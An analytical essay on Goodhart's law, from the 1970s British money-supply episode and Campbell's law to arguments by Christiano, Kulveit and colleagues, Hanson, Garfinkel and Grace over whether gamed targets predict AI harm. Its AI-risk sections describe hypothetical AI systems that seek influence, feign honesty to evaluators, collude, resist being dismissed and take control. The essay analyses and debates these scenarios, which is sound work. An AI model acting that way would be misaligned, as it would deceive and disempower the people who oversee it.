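# What Gamed Targets in Human Institutions Show About the Danger of AI Systems Optimizing Proxies

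## Measures, targets and what the historical record is asked to show

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number which tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the number to control behavior. In colonial Hanoi, for example, the French government tried to end a plague of rats by paying citizens for each rat tail they handed in. The University of Bonn (2023) recounts that people soon saw rats without tails running about the city, presumably because catchers had let them go to breed, and that a few residents set up rat farms.

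That story illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *goal* is what the body that sets the target wants, in this case fewer rats. Tails were the *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Once the government paid for tails, they became a *target*, which is a proxy with reward or punishment attached. Clipping a rat's tail and letting the rat go was *gaming*, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. Gaming ranges from narrowing effort to falsifying records. The government was the *principal*, the party that delegates a task, and each rat catcher was an *agent*, the party that carries it out. A principal who cannot watch the agents work will often pay them more than it takes to hire them, and economists call the excess an *agency rent*.

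*Optimization pressure* is how hard the catchers search for a higher count, and over how many options. It is higher in a city with commercial rat farms than in a city where a few people clip tails. A government that doubts the count needs an *audit measure*, a second measure of the same goal with no reward attached, such as a tally of live rats in a sample of sewers. *Correction* means detecting the failure and then repairing, replacing or dropping the target.

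AI developers are principals too. They train a system by adjusting it, over very many trials, to score higher on some signal, such as a human rating or a software test. A system is *reward hacking* when it scores well without doing what its developers meant the signal to reward. This resembles the rat-tail case closely enough that people who disagree about the dangers of AI cite the same historical cases.

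### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart coined the phrase while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, writing about money. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they used the quantity of money as a guide. Each country chose whichever measure of that quantity had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain had a narrow measure, M1, and a broad one, M3, which included interest-bearing deposits and was the official measure.

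In September 1971 the British authorities dropped their ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up the agreement that had fixed their interest rates. Hacche examined the effect on the Bank of England's statistics in a 1974 Bank research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. He fitted an equation that predicted M3 from income, prices and interest rates to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971, then used it to predict the next ten quarters. Its predictions were too low in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for M1 had errors that large in only two quarters.

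Goodhart (2014) explained in *Competition and Credit Control* how M3 became misleading. Under the old agreement, the gap between the interest rates on loans and deposits was fixed. After 1971 the banks competed for deposits, the gap narrowed, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative. A company with an unused overdraft could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money in another and keep the difference. Each round of this "merry-go-round" raised M3, though nobody had bought or made anything. The Bank's calls for "special deposits", one of its main instruments, were meant to restrict the banks' funds but in practice narrowed the gap further. Goodhart had warned inside the Bank in February 1971 that M3 would mislead after the reform and that M1 deserved more weight. His advice reached the Treasury in "considerably muted form" and had no effect.

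At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law*, an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Links between money and income were breaking down in many countries, as might be expected after the oil shock, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had picked as its target.

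The British episode fits the popular version of the law only loosely. Nobody was rewarded for moving M3, and the companies on the merry-go-round wanted the interest margin and had no reason to think about the money supply. The regularity broke down largely because the authorities had changed the rules under which it formed.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who evaluated public programs, was writing about people when he argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is Campbell's law, though he counted it as two laws. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One of his clearest cases was the achievement test. He thought these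 tests could be good indicators of schooling when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose their value and distort teaching once scores become the aim. A program in Texarkana had paid contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and an outside evaluator found the contractors teaching the answers to items on the final test.

The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the degree class. The more everyone expects an upper second, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

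Whether Goodhart or Campbell came first is mildly disputed. Goodhart spoke in July 1975, while Campbell's paper is dated December 1976 but grew out of a version he gave in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell was probably first.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each described how a measure tends to become less reliable when it is used as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms that cause this into four types.

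*Regressional* failure is the most basic. Write the proxy as the goal plus noise, M = G + noise. Anyone who picks out high values of M picks out high G and lucky noise together, so G comes out lower than M promised. Suppose a firm hires on a test in which ability and luck vary equally, each along a bell curve. A candidate who scores 20 points above the average will, on average, be only 10 points above it in ability. The firm still does better than it would by hiring at random. It just does less well than the scores suggest, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure escapes this. (Whether harder selection can ever turn the gain into a loss depends on how common extreme errors are.)

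*Extremal* failure happens when a measure moves outside the range in which anyone observed its link to the goal. Suppose staff in an office work between 35 and 45 hours a week, and those who work longer finish more. The manager starts promoting whoever logs the most hours. Soon some people log 80, and nobody can tell from the old relationship how much a person gets done in the eightieth hour. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this failure. In one, the original model was a simplification that was accurate enough in the middle of the range, as a straight line can approximate a gentle curve. In the other, the model was right where people tested it, but a different process takes over further out. Their example is a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

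In *causal* failure, the principal intervenes on the proxy, or on something that connects it with the goal, and the intervention breaks the link. This can happen without extreme values. For example, students who come to class tend to learn more, partly because keen students are more likely to come. A college that makes attendance compulsory will fill its seats, but Manheim notes that it may gain nothing if the additional students sleep or disrupt the lesson. In a milder case, a teacher coaches general test-taking skills, and the results of two tests that used to identify the same pupils as strong then match less closely. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the pupils need not be worse off.

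In *adversarial* failure, an agent with its own goals does the damage. It may exploit a measure that it knows the principal will use, or the principal may have created the motive by paying for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures of the paid kind "cobra effects", after a bounty on cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. Hanoi's rat farms are another example of adversarial failure, as is a case that Campbell took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also use plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

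The four mechanisms often occur together, and the police case plausibly has some of each. The taxonomy describes them but not the size of their effects. Manheim and Garrabrant say the size depends on how much power someone directs at optimizing the proxy, which is why they think the problem is especially pressing for AI.

### A spoiled measure and a worse outcome

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal. A measure can stop being informative without leaving people worse off than they would have been with no target, but many writers on Goodhart's law infer the harm from the lost information without noticing.

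The British money supply shows that a measure can clearly fail while the harm from its failure remains close to unknowable. Hacche's figures leave little doubt that M3 had become a bad guide by 1973. Goodhart stands by his judgment of the time that much of the growth in M3 was "artificial, and of little significance for the ‘real’ economy". But not all of it was. A study that Treasury officials circulated in October 1973 attributed perhaps a third of that year's overshoot to the merry-go-round, and found that underlying credit had grown considerably faster than expected. Inflation later peaked above 25%, but by then an oil shock and a policy of indexing wages to prices were also at work, and Goodhart declines to apportion the blame.

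A count can also stay accurate while the work behind it gets worse. Campbell describes employment offices that rated their staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. Without needing to fake placements, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Sometimes the measure becomes less informative and the goal suffers too. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for the number of questions asked. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning.

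Telling these situations apart takes an audit measure and some idea of what would have happened without the target. The audit measure must have no stakes attached, as Campbell illustrated with an example from Chicago. The city took elaborate precautions with voting and very few with the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always meant jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had bothered to corrupt it.

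Each historical case in the following sections is graded on a four-level scale. The scale was created for this report and is not established in the literature.

- **Level 1:** agents inflate the proxy, but the goal still improves.
- **Level 2:** the goal does not move.
- **Level 3:** the goal ends lower than it would have without the target.
- **Level 4:** the target leads to grave harm beyond the goal, and the harm is hard to undo.

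The hiring test is a level 1 failure, compulsory attendance with sleeping students is level 2, and marks for questions are level 3. The Hanoi rat bounty could be any of the three. It was level 3, as people tell it, only if the farms added more rats than the bounty removed, and the number of tails collected doesn't show whether they did. Level 4 is a different kind of failure from level 3, since a factory can meet its owner's goal in full and still poison the river.

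The scale measures how bad a failure was, not how common such failures are. Cases become famous because they went wrong in a striking way, and a bounty that worked is less likely to be retold. A list of famous failures is therefore weak evidence about the average target. It is better evidence about how bad failures can get, which is how people use it when they argue about AI.

If most of the recorded cases fall at levels 1 to 3, and institutions usually noticed the problem and made repairs, the record could be read in three ways. It may suggest a limit on the harm to expect from AI systems trained on proxies, because people have lived through many cases of gaming under strong incentives. It may understate that harm, because optimization pressure drives severity and AI systems can apply far more of it than the people in these cases could. Or it may support neither conclusion, because a trained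 system differs so much from an organization full of people that the record of one is weak evidence about the other.

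## The view that past failures understate the harm from AI

Some researchers accept that most gamed targets of the past did limited damage, but still expect AI systems trained on proxies to do far more. They think the damage stayed limited because people could search only so hard for ways to game a target, and their overseers could usually work out what was going on. They expect AI to weaken both limits.

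The best-known version of this view is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. He thought a real AI failure would probably look more ordinary than the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. In the first part of the failure he described, people slowly lose control of society while the measures they track improve. In the second, AI systems that seek influence for themselves turn against the institutions that rely on them. Neither part requires a sudden jump in what AI can do. Christiano wrote that faster progress would make both worse, but that he was "scared even if we have several years".

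### Getting what you measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever would move him. These methods suit any goal that can be measured easily and soon. But no quick test can show whether the campaigner has helped Bob decide if he *should* vote for Alice, because that depends on what sort of society he wants and whether Alice would help bring it about. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well.

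Institutions already tend to pursue the goals they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. A police department might try a few ways of lowering its crime figures in a decade, whereas a training process can try millions of strategies. So far, people have been able to steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. He expects that kind of reasoning to lose ground to methods refined by trial and error, until "powerful optimization with easily-measurable goals" determines where society goes.

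People will use proxies to direct these methods, and the proxies will no longer match what they stood for. Profit stands for the value a company delivers to its customers, but in the end the most profitable course will mostly be to manipulate customers, capture regulators, extort and steal. Investors who want to do some good with their gains will be surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have. Police forces will reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators will pass laws that seem to help constituents, and increasingly convincing stories about those laws will make it harder for constituents to tell whether they do.

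The police and legislator examples are the most worrying, because complaints and voters' judgment are among the ways people find out that a target has gone wrong. A system that optimizes those signals makes the proxy unreliable and also makes it harder for people to notice and correct the problem.

Christiano expects correction to work for a while, as people notice the problems, improve the proxies and add rules against the worst abuses. But as the economy grows more complex, he expects this work to become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will hand it to systems that also learned by trial and error on something easy to measure. Later attempts at large reforms will then meet resistance from millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals.

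There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense it, and some will back populist reforms that miss the cause. A country that holds back AI will fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people will disagree in good faith, because for a time people really will be getting richer, and because the forces at work will look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems.

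If Christiano is right, the early years of his scenario resemble the past, so a long list of mild, mostly repaired failures is about what he would expect to see. Someone who expected no catastrophe would predict the same list, so the historical record doesn't favor either view.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that correction stops working. Christiano explains why AI should help more with measurable goals than with unmeasurable ones, but he says much less about why oversight must be among the things it helps less with. An AI system that helps an auditor read a company's accounts was itself trained on some proxy for good auditing, but it may still be better at detecting cheating than the company's systems are at hiding it. The outcome depends on how good that proxy is and how fast each side improves relative to the other, and Christiano's scenario depends on assumptions about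 both.

### Systems that seek influence

In the other half of the scenario, training generates and adjusts a huge number of *policies*, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that understands the world well and wants to expand its own influence would score well, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. We therefore can't use the score to distinguish it from a policy that simply wants to do the job.

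Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason to worry is that many goals would lead a system to do so, while few match what its developers intended. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if a later, more capable system had a slightly wrong idea of its goal, it could improve its score equally well by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more. Christiano finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking appears by default, and possible, though less likely, that it appears almost every time even if developers work hard to prevent it.

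Once AI systems seek influence, screening them can make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppressing influence-seeking systems works only while the people or programs checking them can outthink them.

For a long time the influence-seekers would be useful and look harmless. A few would fail openly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, and people would fix those failures. Christiano worries that if people handle the small failures well, there may never be a medium-sized one that prompts a larger response. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, many systems would fail together when society could no longer recover without them. The systems would then gain more by controlling what comes after than by continuing to cooperate, and people could not remove them. Or there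 may be no visible disaster, and a general would one day give an order that nobody carries out. A reader replying to the post warned that its calm tone could mislead, because by that stage any army that mattered would consist of machines.

This part of the argument depends almost entirely on how often training produces AI systems that seek influence. Bureaucrats and companies that care mainly about growing are at most a loose analogy for such systems. Developers have already seen reward hacking in trained systems, but a system that cheats on a test does not necessarily seek influence.

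### Ordinary rents and a later loss

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson 2019) interprets Christiano as predicting agency rents far larger than economists have found. When two researchers later asked Christiano whether his scenario implied this, he said it did not. He expects AI systems to earn rents of a fairly ordinary size, because people cannot see everything the systems know and do. In his scenario, these rents make AI systems collectively richer, and humanity faces a rival for the first time.

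He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it ends in conflict. At first, people lose their share of influence over the future, which they care about as well as their wealth. They become poorer in absolute terms only if a conflict follows, whether a war or a race for scarce resources.

On this account, the main loss occurs outside the delegated work and after it is done. Each task might be no worse than level 1 on the severity scale, while their combined effect leads to level 4. Grading past targets one at a time would miss such a loss.

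In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why people could not simply take the influence back. He imagined society delegating its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. There would then be no other workforce to turn to, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. He said that almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems as people of a sort, would not want to go back.

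The clarification doesn't fit well with the original post, in which companies end up extorting and stealing. Its claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it depends on AI systems keeping what they earn. At present a system's earnings belong to the company that runs it, and a system that its operator shuts down after each task cannot save. If the owners collect the rents, wealth may become dangerously concentrated among a few people, which would be a different failure from the one Christiano describes.

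### More power behind the same proxy

Christiano's argument takes as a premise Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that optimizing a proxy more powerfully leads to larger failures. If they are right, a flawed measure that did little harm when people optimized it could do a great deal when a more powerful system does. In one of their examples, a planner uses measurements of wind speed to decide where to put windmills. A few windmills barely affect the wind, but a large number in one area can slow it enough to make the original measurements useless.

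However, the premise does not show that stronger optimization leaves people worse off. In the hiring test described earlier, a candidate whose lead in score is twice as large has, on average, a lead in ability that is also twice as large. Selecting harder on the score widens the gap between score and ability, but the firm still hires a better worker. Stronger optimization turns a gain into a loss only when something else is also true, such as the measure behaving differently at extreme values or the agent working against the principal.

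### Institutions that no longer need people

Even an institution that measures badly may have a reason not to ruin people, because it needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this dependence. It holds that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. People rarely notice how much this dependence matters because they have never lived without it.

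A state that lives on income tax, for instance, has a motive to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. A ruler who needs soldiers has to consider whether they would agree to fire on a crowd. Companies need staff, who can strike, resign or refuse an order.

AI that does people's work more cheaply removes institutions' need for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate control over institutions weakens as well, since a voter or customer with no income and no economic role has less to bargain with. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system also spreads to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the laws that govern them. People might eventually control too few resources to look after themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think all of this could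 follow from incremental progress, without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* has a partial precedent in the rentier state, whose government is funded largely by oil or similar revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it became rich from oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on retired people, who neither work nor fight. This might be because law and custom protect people the state does not need, or only because pensioners vote and have children who work.

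Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on people letting the change happen while they can still stop it, and this is its weakest point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse and that the people in it mostly look on. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and expect a security force equipped with AI to contain it. That may be true late in the process, but in the early years governments would still need human police and workers.

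Jedlička's historical examples help his case less. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. His point about differences between countries is stronger. The European Union, with its protections for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States, so a single, permanent worldwide outcome seems unlikely. Christiano would presumably reply that the more cautious countries fall behind.

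### Predictions that evidence can test

Each of these arguments commits its holders to something that the historical record or experiments on AI could contradict.

- **Harm should grow with optimization pressure.** Where agents searched harder or had more ways to raise the proxy, the goal should have suffered more. In experiments with AI systems, pushing further on a proxy should at some point make the goal worse. If the goal usually just levels off, Christiano's first part loses much of its force.
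- **Correction should fail where agents know more than their overseers or can influence them.** Sophisticated gaming by rich organizations should have lasted longer than crude gaming by weak ones. It would count against the view if outsiders with small budgets had regularly exposed the sophisticated kind and forced repairs.
- **Institutions should have treated people worse when they needed them less.** Governments that could ignore those whom a target hurt should have let worse failures run for longer than governments that depended on their votes or their work.
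- **People's economic role and their say in decisions should shrink as AI takes over more work.** Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labor's share of national income, ideally with AI's share counted separately from that of other capital. A falling labor share would be weak evidence by itself, since ordinary automation can cause one.
- **Teams that rely on AI should win even when their work reflects human values less well.** The researchers behind *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, describe this as a route from individual use to the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If customers and voters consistently turned away from such work, competition would slow the process down.

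Only research on trained AI systems, not the historical record, can test how often training produces systems that seek influence. But a capable system that seeks influence would have strong reason to behave well while researchers were watching.

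## The view that past failures limit the harm to expect from AI

Christiano and Kulveit's group think past failures stayed mild because of limits that AI will remove. Other writers treat the mild record as better evidence of what to expect from AI. They argue that people have long delegated work to agents who were cleverer than they were and wanted different things, and have usually benefited. The economist Robin Hanson bases this argument on the theory of delegation, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel on history since the industrial revolution, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts on the conduct of corporations. None of them claims to have shown that AI is safe, but they argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why AI would break the pattern.

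### Losses that grow with the work

Hanson had made a similar argument in 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky feared that a small, obscure system might improve itself so quickly that it took over the world in a weekend. Hanson answered that economists who study growth have found that most innovation comes in small steps, spread over many industries and places, and that most of the world has gained from even the biggest inventions. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he raises the same sort of objection against Christiano, this time from the economics of principals and agents.

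Agency rents are only one of the losses that delegation can cause. If a driver puts off a repair because she distrusts her garage, and her car then breaks down, she is worse off but the mechanic has gained nothing. Hanson calls this *agency failure*, meaning that the principal gets less of what she wants, whether or not the agent earns more.

He finds it plausible that both costs grow roughly in proportion to the work. Suppose a landowner would earn nothing from her estate without a steward. With one, the estate yields $100,000 a year, and she keeps $80,000 after losing a fifth to rents and failures. If the yield grows tenfold, her loss grows to $200,000, but she keeps $800,000, and the steward gains too. She would be worse off than if she had hired nobody only if her losses exceeded the estate's entire yield. Hanson takes Christiano to predict losses that large.

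He gives no data for the proportional rule, so it is only a default. It would fail if smarter agents took a larger share. His main reason for thinking they don't is that the rents in economists' models are usually modest, even though the models typically assume that the agent reasons perfectly in every situation.

Suppose a job will cost a contractor either $10,000 or $14,000, and only the contractor knows which. A client who must have the job done offers $14,000, so a contractor with the lower cost keeps an extra $4,000. A genius with the same cost would also keep $4,000, because the extra profit depends on what the client can't see, and more intelligence doesn't widen the gap between the two costs. Critics reply that such models leave out the dangerous cases, since they usually assume the client knows everything the contractor could do.

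According to Hanson, economists have found many things that make delegation harder, but the agent's intelligence is not one of them. Delegation is harder when the agent's information and actions are hidden from rival agents as well as from the principal, when results are a noisy guide to effort, and when either side is impatient or averse to risk. It is also harder when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another, and when principals can threaten extreme outcomes.

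Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a cleverer adviser, or when all the available advisers become cleverer, and he suspects the child does better. The second case is closer to AI, where progress improves the whole pool, and the child has some protection in that case because advisers can expose one another. But a young monarch also has relatives, courts and nobles who are as shrewd as the advisers and not on the payroll. The example is less comforting if every capable adult in the kingdom is an adviser. Hanson also relies on intuition and offers no tally of how child monarchs fared, though there have been many and historians could check.

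He concludes that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different, and he points out that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers under "principal-agent". But a field can be that large without anyone in it having looked for an agent far more capable than its principal. Some of the difficulties on Hanson's own list could also apply strongly to AI, which makes them candidates for the special feature. For example, developers can run thousands of copies of one system. That makes each agent easier to replace, which should shrink rents, but it may also help the agents coordinate, which should make delegation harder.

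Hanson adds that even an unusually severe problem would not justify much work so far in advance, just as people in the year 1000 would have gained little by worrying about cars or nuclear weapons. This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because developers now have capable systems to study.

Christiano later clarified that he expects rents of ordinary size, so Hanson's main objection doesn't apply to his view. It still applies to anyone who reads the first part of his scenario as saying that delegating to AI will itself make people poorer. The exchange went little further. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel complained that debate over an argument used to justify treating AI as an existential risk shouldn't end with a ten-minute blog post and a five-minute criticism of it. He wanted somebody to go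 through the economics properly.

### Two centuries of proxies

Garfinkel objected to the first part of Christiano's scenario when talking to two researchers who were checking it against the economics. He argued that since the industrial revolution, people have used more and more proxies and optimized them more heavily, yet things have kept getting better.

A longer version of his argument could start with profit, Christiano's own example of a proxy that diverges from what it stands for. Companies have pursued profit for two centuries with steadily better tools, including cost accounting, advertising, market research and computers. Each tool let them search harder for whatever raises profit, including ways of misleading customers, and some companies did mislead them. Yet customers today can buy better medicine and cheaper clothes than anyone could in 1850. If optimizing a proxy harder generally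 harmed the goal, the harm should be visible by now.

The claim that life has improved also needs to be checked against a measure that is hard to inflate. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session after the interview, Garfinkel noted that income per person began to grow at a consistently much higher rate with the industrial revolution. Governments now target that number, so a skeptic might discount it. Life expectancy is much harder to inflate, and it has also risen greatly.

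The trend can't show how much the proxies had to do with it. Vaccines and clean water would have lengthened lives under almost any system of targets, and lives might have improved faster under better ones. An average over two centuries and many countries also hides a great deal, including famines. So the trend is evidence against the idea that optimizing proxies harder always does more harm, but it is much weaker evidence about how bad the worst case can be.

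One possible reason the harm stayed within bounds is that people looked at what the optimizer produced and declined to act on it. In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He decided to use it to plan his diet, so he collected careful data on foods and told his wife that he would eat whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up on the computer's plans and ate sensibly.

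A much stronger optimizer had found much sillier answers, and nobody came to harm, because a person read each answer before acting on it. That protection is weaker when a system acts by itself, or when the mistake is harder to notice than an answer that calls for 500 gallons of vinegar.

Garfinkel expects people to catch such mistakes in AI because a system's goals and abilities take shape together during training. If a developer trained a house-cleaning robot only to minimize dust, its behavior would look wrong long before it could take over the world, and probably before it could turn a doorknob. The developer would have every reason to fix it, since the robot would be useless. Garfinkel also expects that, for the jobs people most want done, developers won't be able to write a usable measure by hand, so they will have to find ways to teach systems what people prefer before they have a product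 to sell.

On this view, an accidental catastrophe requires that training methods that look promising still produce systems willing to kill on a vast scale, and that nobody notices the fault until such a system exists. Garfinkel doubts both. He expects progress to be fairly continuous, with countless training runs producing many different systems over years, so that failed or minor deceptions come to light before a disastrous one. He thinks the risk would presumably be higher if one system suddenly leapt ahead of the rest. He put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which he still considered more than enough to justify a lot of work.

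However, people can notice a fault and still fail to correct it. In the interview that Lempel and colleagues published, Garfinkel himself mentions climate change as something people saw coming and still haven't handled adequately. He thinks the warning left them better off than if the climate had changed overnight, which is surely right. The house-cleaning robot is an easy case because its owner suffers from the fault and can switch it off. A company whose AI system misleads other people's customers has less reason to look closely for faults.

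*The Darwinian Honeymoon*, an essay on human progress, gives a different kind of answer to the claim that life has improved. It argues that competition can be good for those caught up in it at first, then stop being good as optimization becomes more advanced. Its example is the chicken, whose wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, numbered perhaps in the tens of millions. People began to domesticate it about seven thousand years ago, and by 1700 there were maybe a billion chickens. Judged by numbers, the species had done well. Industrial farming has since multiplied the numbers again, but in conditions that hardly anyone would call good for a chicken.

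The essay attributes the turn to competition, which favors whatever is fittest, and the kind of creature the process started with is almost certainly not the fittest one possible. Applied to people, this is close to Kulveit and colleagues' point about institutions that need people. If it is right, the long upward trend would look the same whether or not a decline was coming. But people had more say in their institutions than chickens have in farming, and they won part of the improvement by voting, striking and passing laws, which the analogy leaves out.

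### The same argument, about corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) addresses a more general case than Christiano's, setting out the usual reasoning in three steps before looking for gaps. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do are valuable. Second, their goals will probably be terrible for people, since nobody knows how to specify good ones or instill them reliably, and since most goals give a system reason to gather power and resources that others need. Third, a group of such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power.

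She then runs the argument again with corporations in place of AI systems.

- Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because that is economically valuable.
- Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that people would want. One that cares only about revenue may be profitable for a while, then gain enough influence to harm society openly in pursuit of more.
- Corporations can do things far beyond any individual, so power and resources should flow to them until they control the future.

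A few parts of the argument, such as the claims about machine learning, don't apply to corporations, but Grace thinks it doesn't need them. It would then follow that corporations will probably ruin the world. Corporations seek power and cause harm, but people don't generally think of them as a threat to human existence, and many are broadly glad to have them. So the argument must be missing something. Perhaps corporations are less dangerous because they consist of people, aren't intelligent enough, or have muddled aims. Grace accepts that any of these might be the explanation, but then the argument about AI has to include that feature and show that AI systems differ from corporations in that respect.

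This argument works as far as it goes, since the three steps can't be enough by themselves to show that AI will cause a catastrophe if they are equally true of something that hasn't caused one. Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Companies have also done serious harm, reaching level 4 of the severity scale, but they haven't caused a disaster for everyone.

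Elsewhere in the essay, Grace gives reasons why cleverer systems might leave the world recognizable. Many skills are used in contests, and when both sides improve, neither gains a large advantage. She imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defense attorneys, with verdicts much as before, and far better advertisements soon meeting far better resistance. In Christiano's campaign example, Bob would have his own AI system to tell him when someone is trying to influence him. This defense depends on Bob having a system as good as the campaign's and using it.

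Buyers might also refuse dangerous systems. An employer often prefers someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the firm's success by unforeseen means, and Grace expects customers to feel the same about AI. They would choose systems that are only as single-minded as is useful, and would value a system less if they couldn't verify its motives. But she concedes that some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyers, who will therefore tolerate more of it than is good for society. Industrial pollution is usually explained the same way.

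### Whether corporations are the right comparison

Defenders of the basic case respond to Grace's challenge by arguing that a corporation, unlike an AI system, has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It contains a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and lose a great deal of effort coordinating with one another. An extremely well-coordinated corporation might be dangerous, but humans have never managed to build one. The defenders argue that AI systems can keep improving, and that developers will keep improving them because people will want harder and harder things done, until some system or group of systems could overpower everyone else. They also think ordinary economic competition could end very badly, but they expect that to take far longer.

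The reply gives Grace what she asked for, but it also makes the conclusion depend on a forecast that AI will surpass organized human beings and the other AI systems working for them. One doubter answered by comparing AI systems to soldiers, whom weapons have made steadily more formidable. Spain's conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 men, and a modern force could presumably do it with far fewer. Nobody concludes that one soldier will eventually conquer the world, because everyone else's weapons improved as well. Coups are the closest counterexample, and many of them fail because the plotters can't trust one another. If that is the right model, the danger depends less on how capable any one AI system becomes than on whether many systems would secretly combine against people. Copies of the same system might find that easier than human plotters do.

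A second objection to Grace is that she picked the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, the fair comparison is with the most powerful organizations, whose record is much worse. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them more than once, which roughly matches Grace's scenario of rapid destruction. They have also seized enormous power over their own populations and killed great numbers of people, partly through famines in which officials worked to production targets and falsified the figures.

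Suppose the people of another Earth had never formed a group larger than a family, and asked whether they should risk creating big organizations. Telling them only about companies would be bad advice.

The record of governments doesn't clearly confirm the basic case, though. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, and not all government disasters are failures of proxies. A nuclear arsenal does what its owners want, so it is evidence about powerful bodies with conflicting goals but little evidence about bad measures. Still, the comparison makes the corporate record less reassuring, because corporations operate under governments. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and it seems plausible that some company would keep them if it could. Corporations may look mild partly because governments are strong enough to restrain them.

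For now, AI developers are also subject to governments. But if their systems came to do much of the work of officials, soldiers and police, governments would have to rely on the systems they were policing, which they have never had to do with any corporation.

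## The view that past failures say little about AI either way

Christiano and Hanson both use the past as evidence about AI, though they draw different conclusions from it. Other writers doubt that it is much evidence, because the conditions under which people set and gamed targets may not hold for AI.

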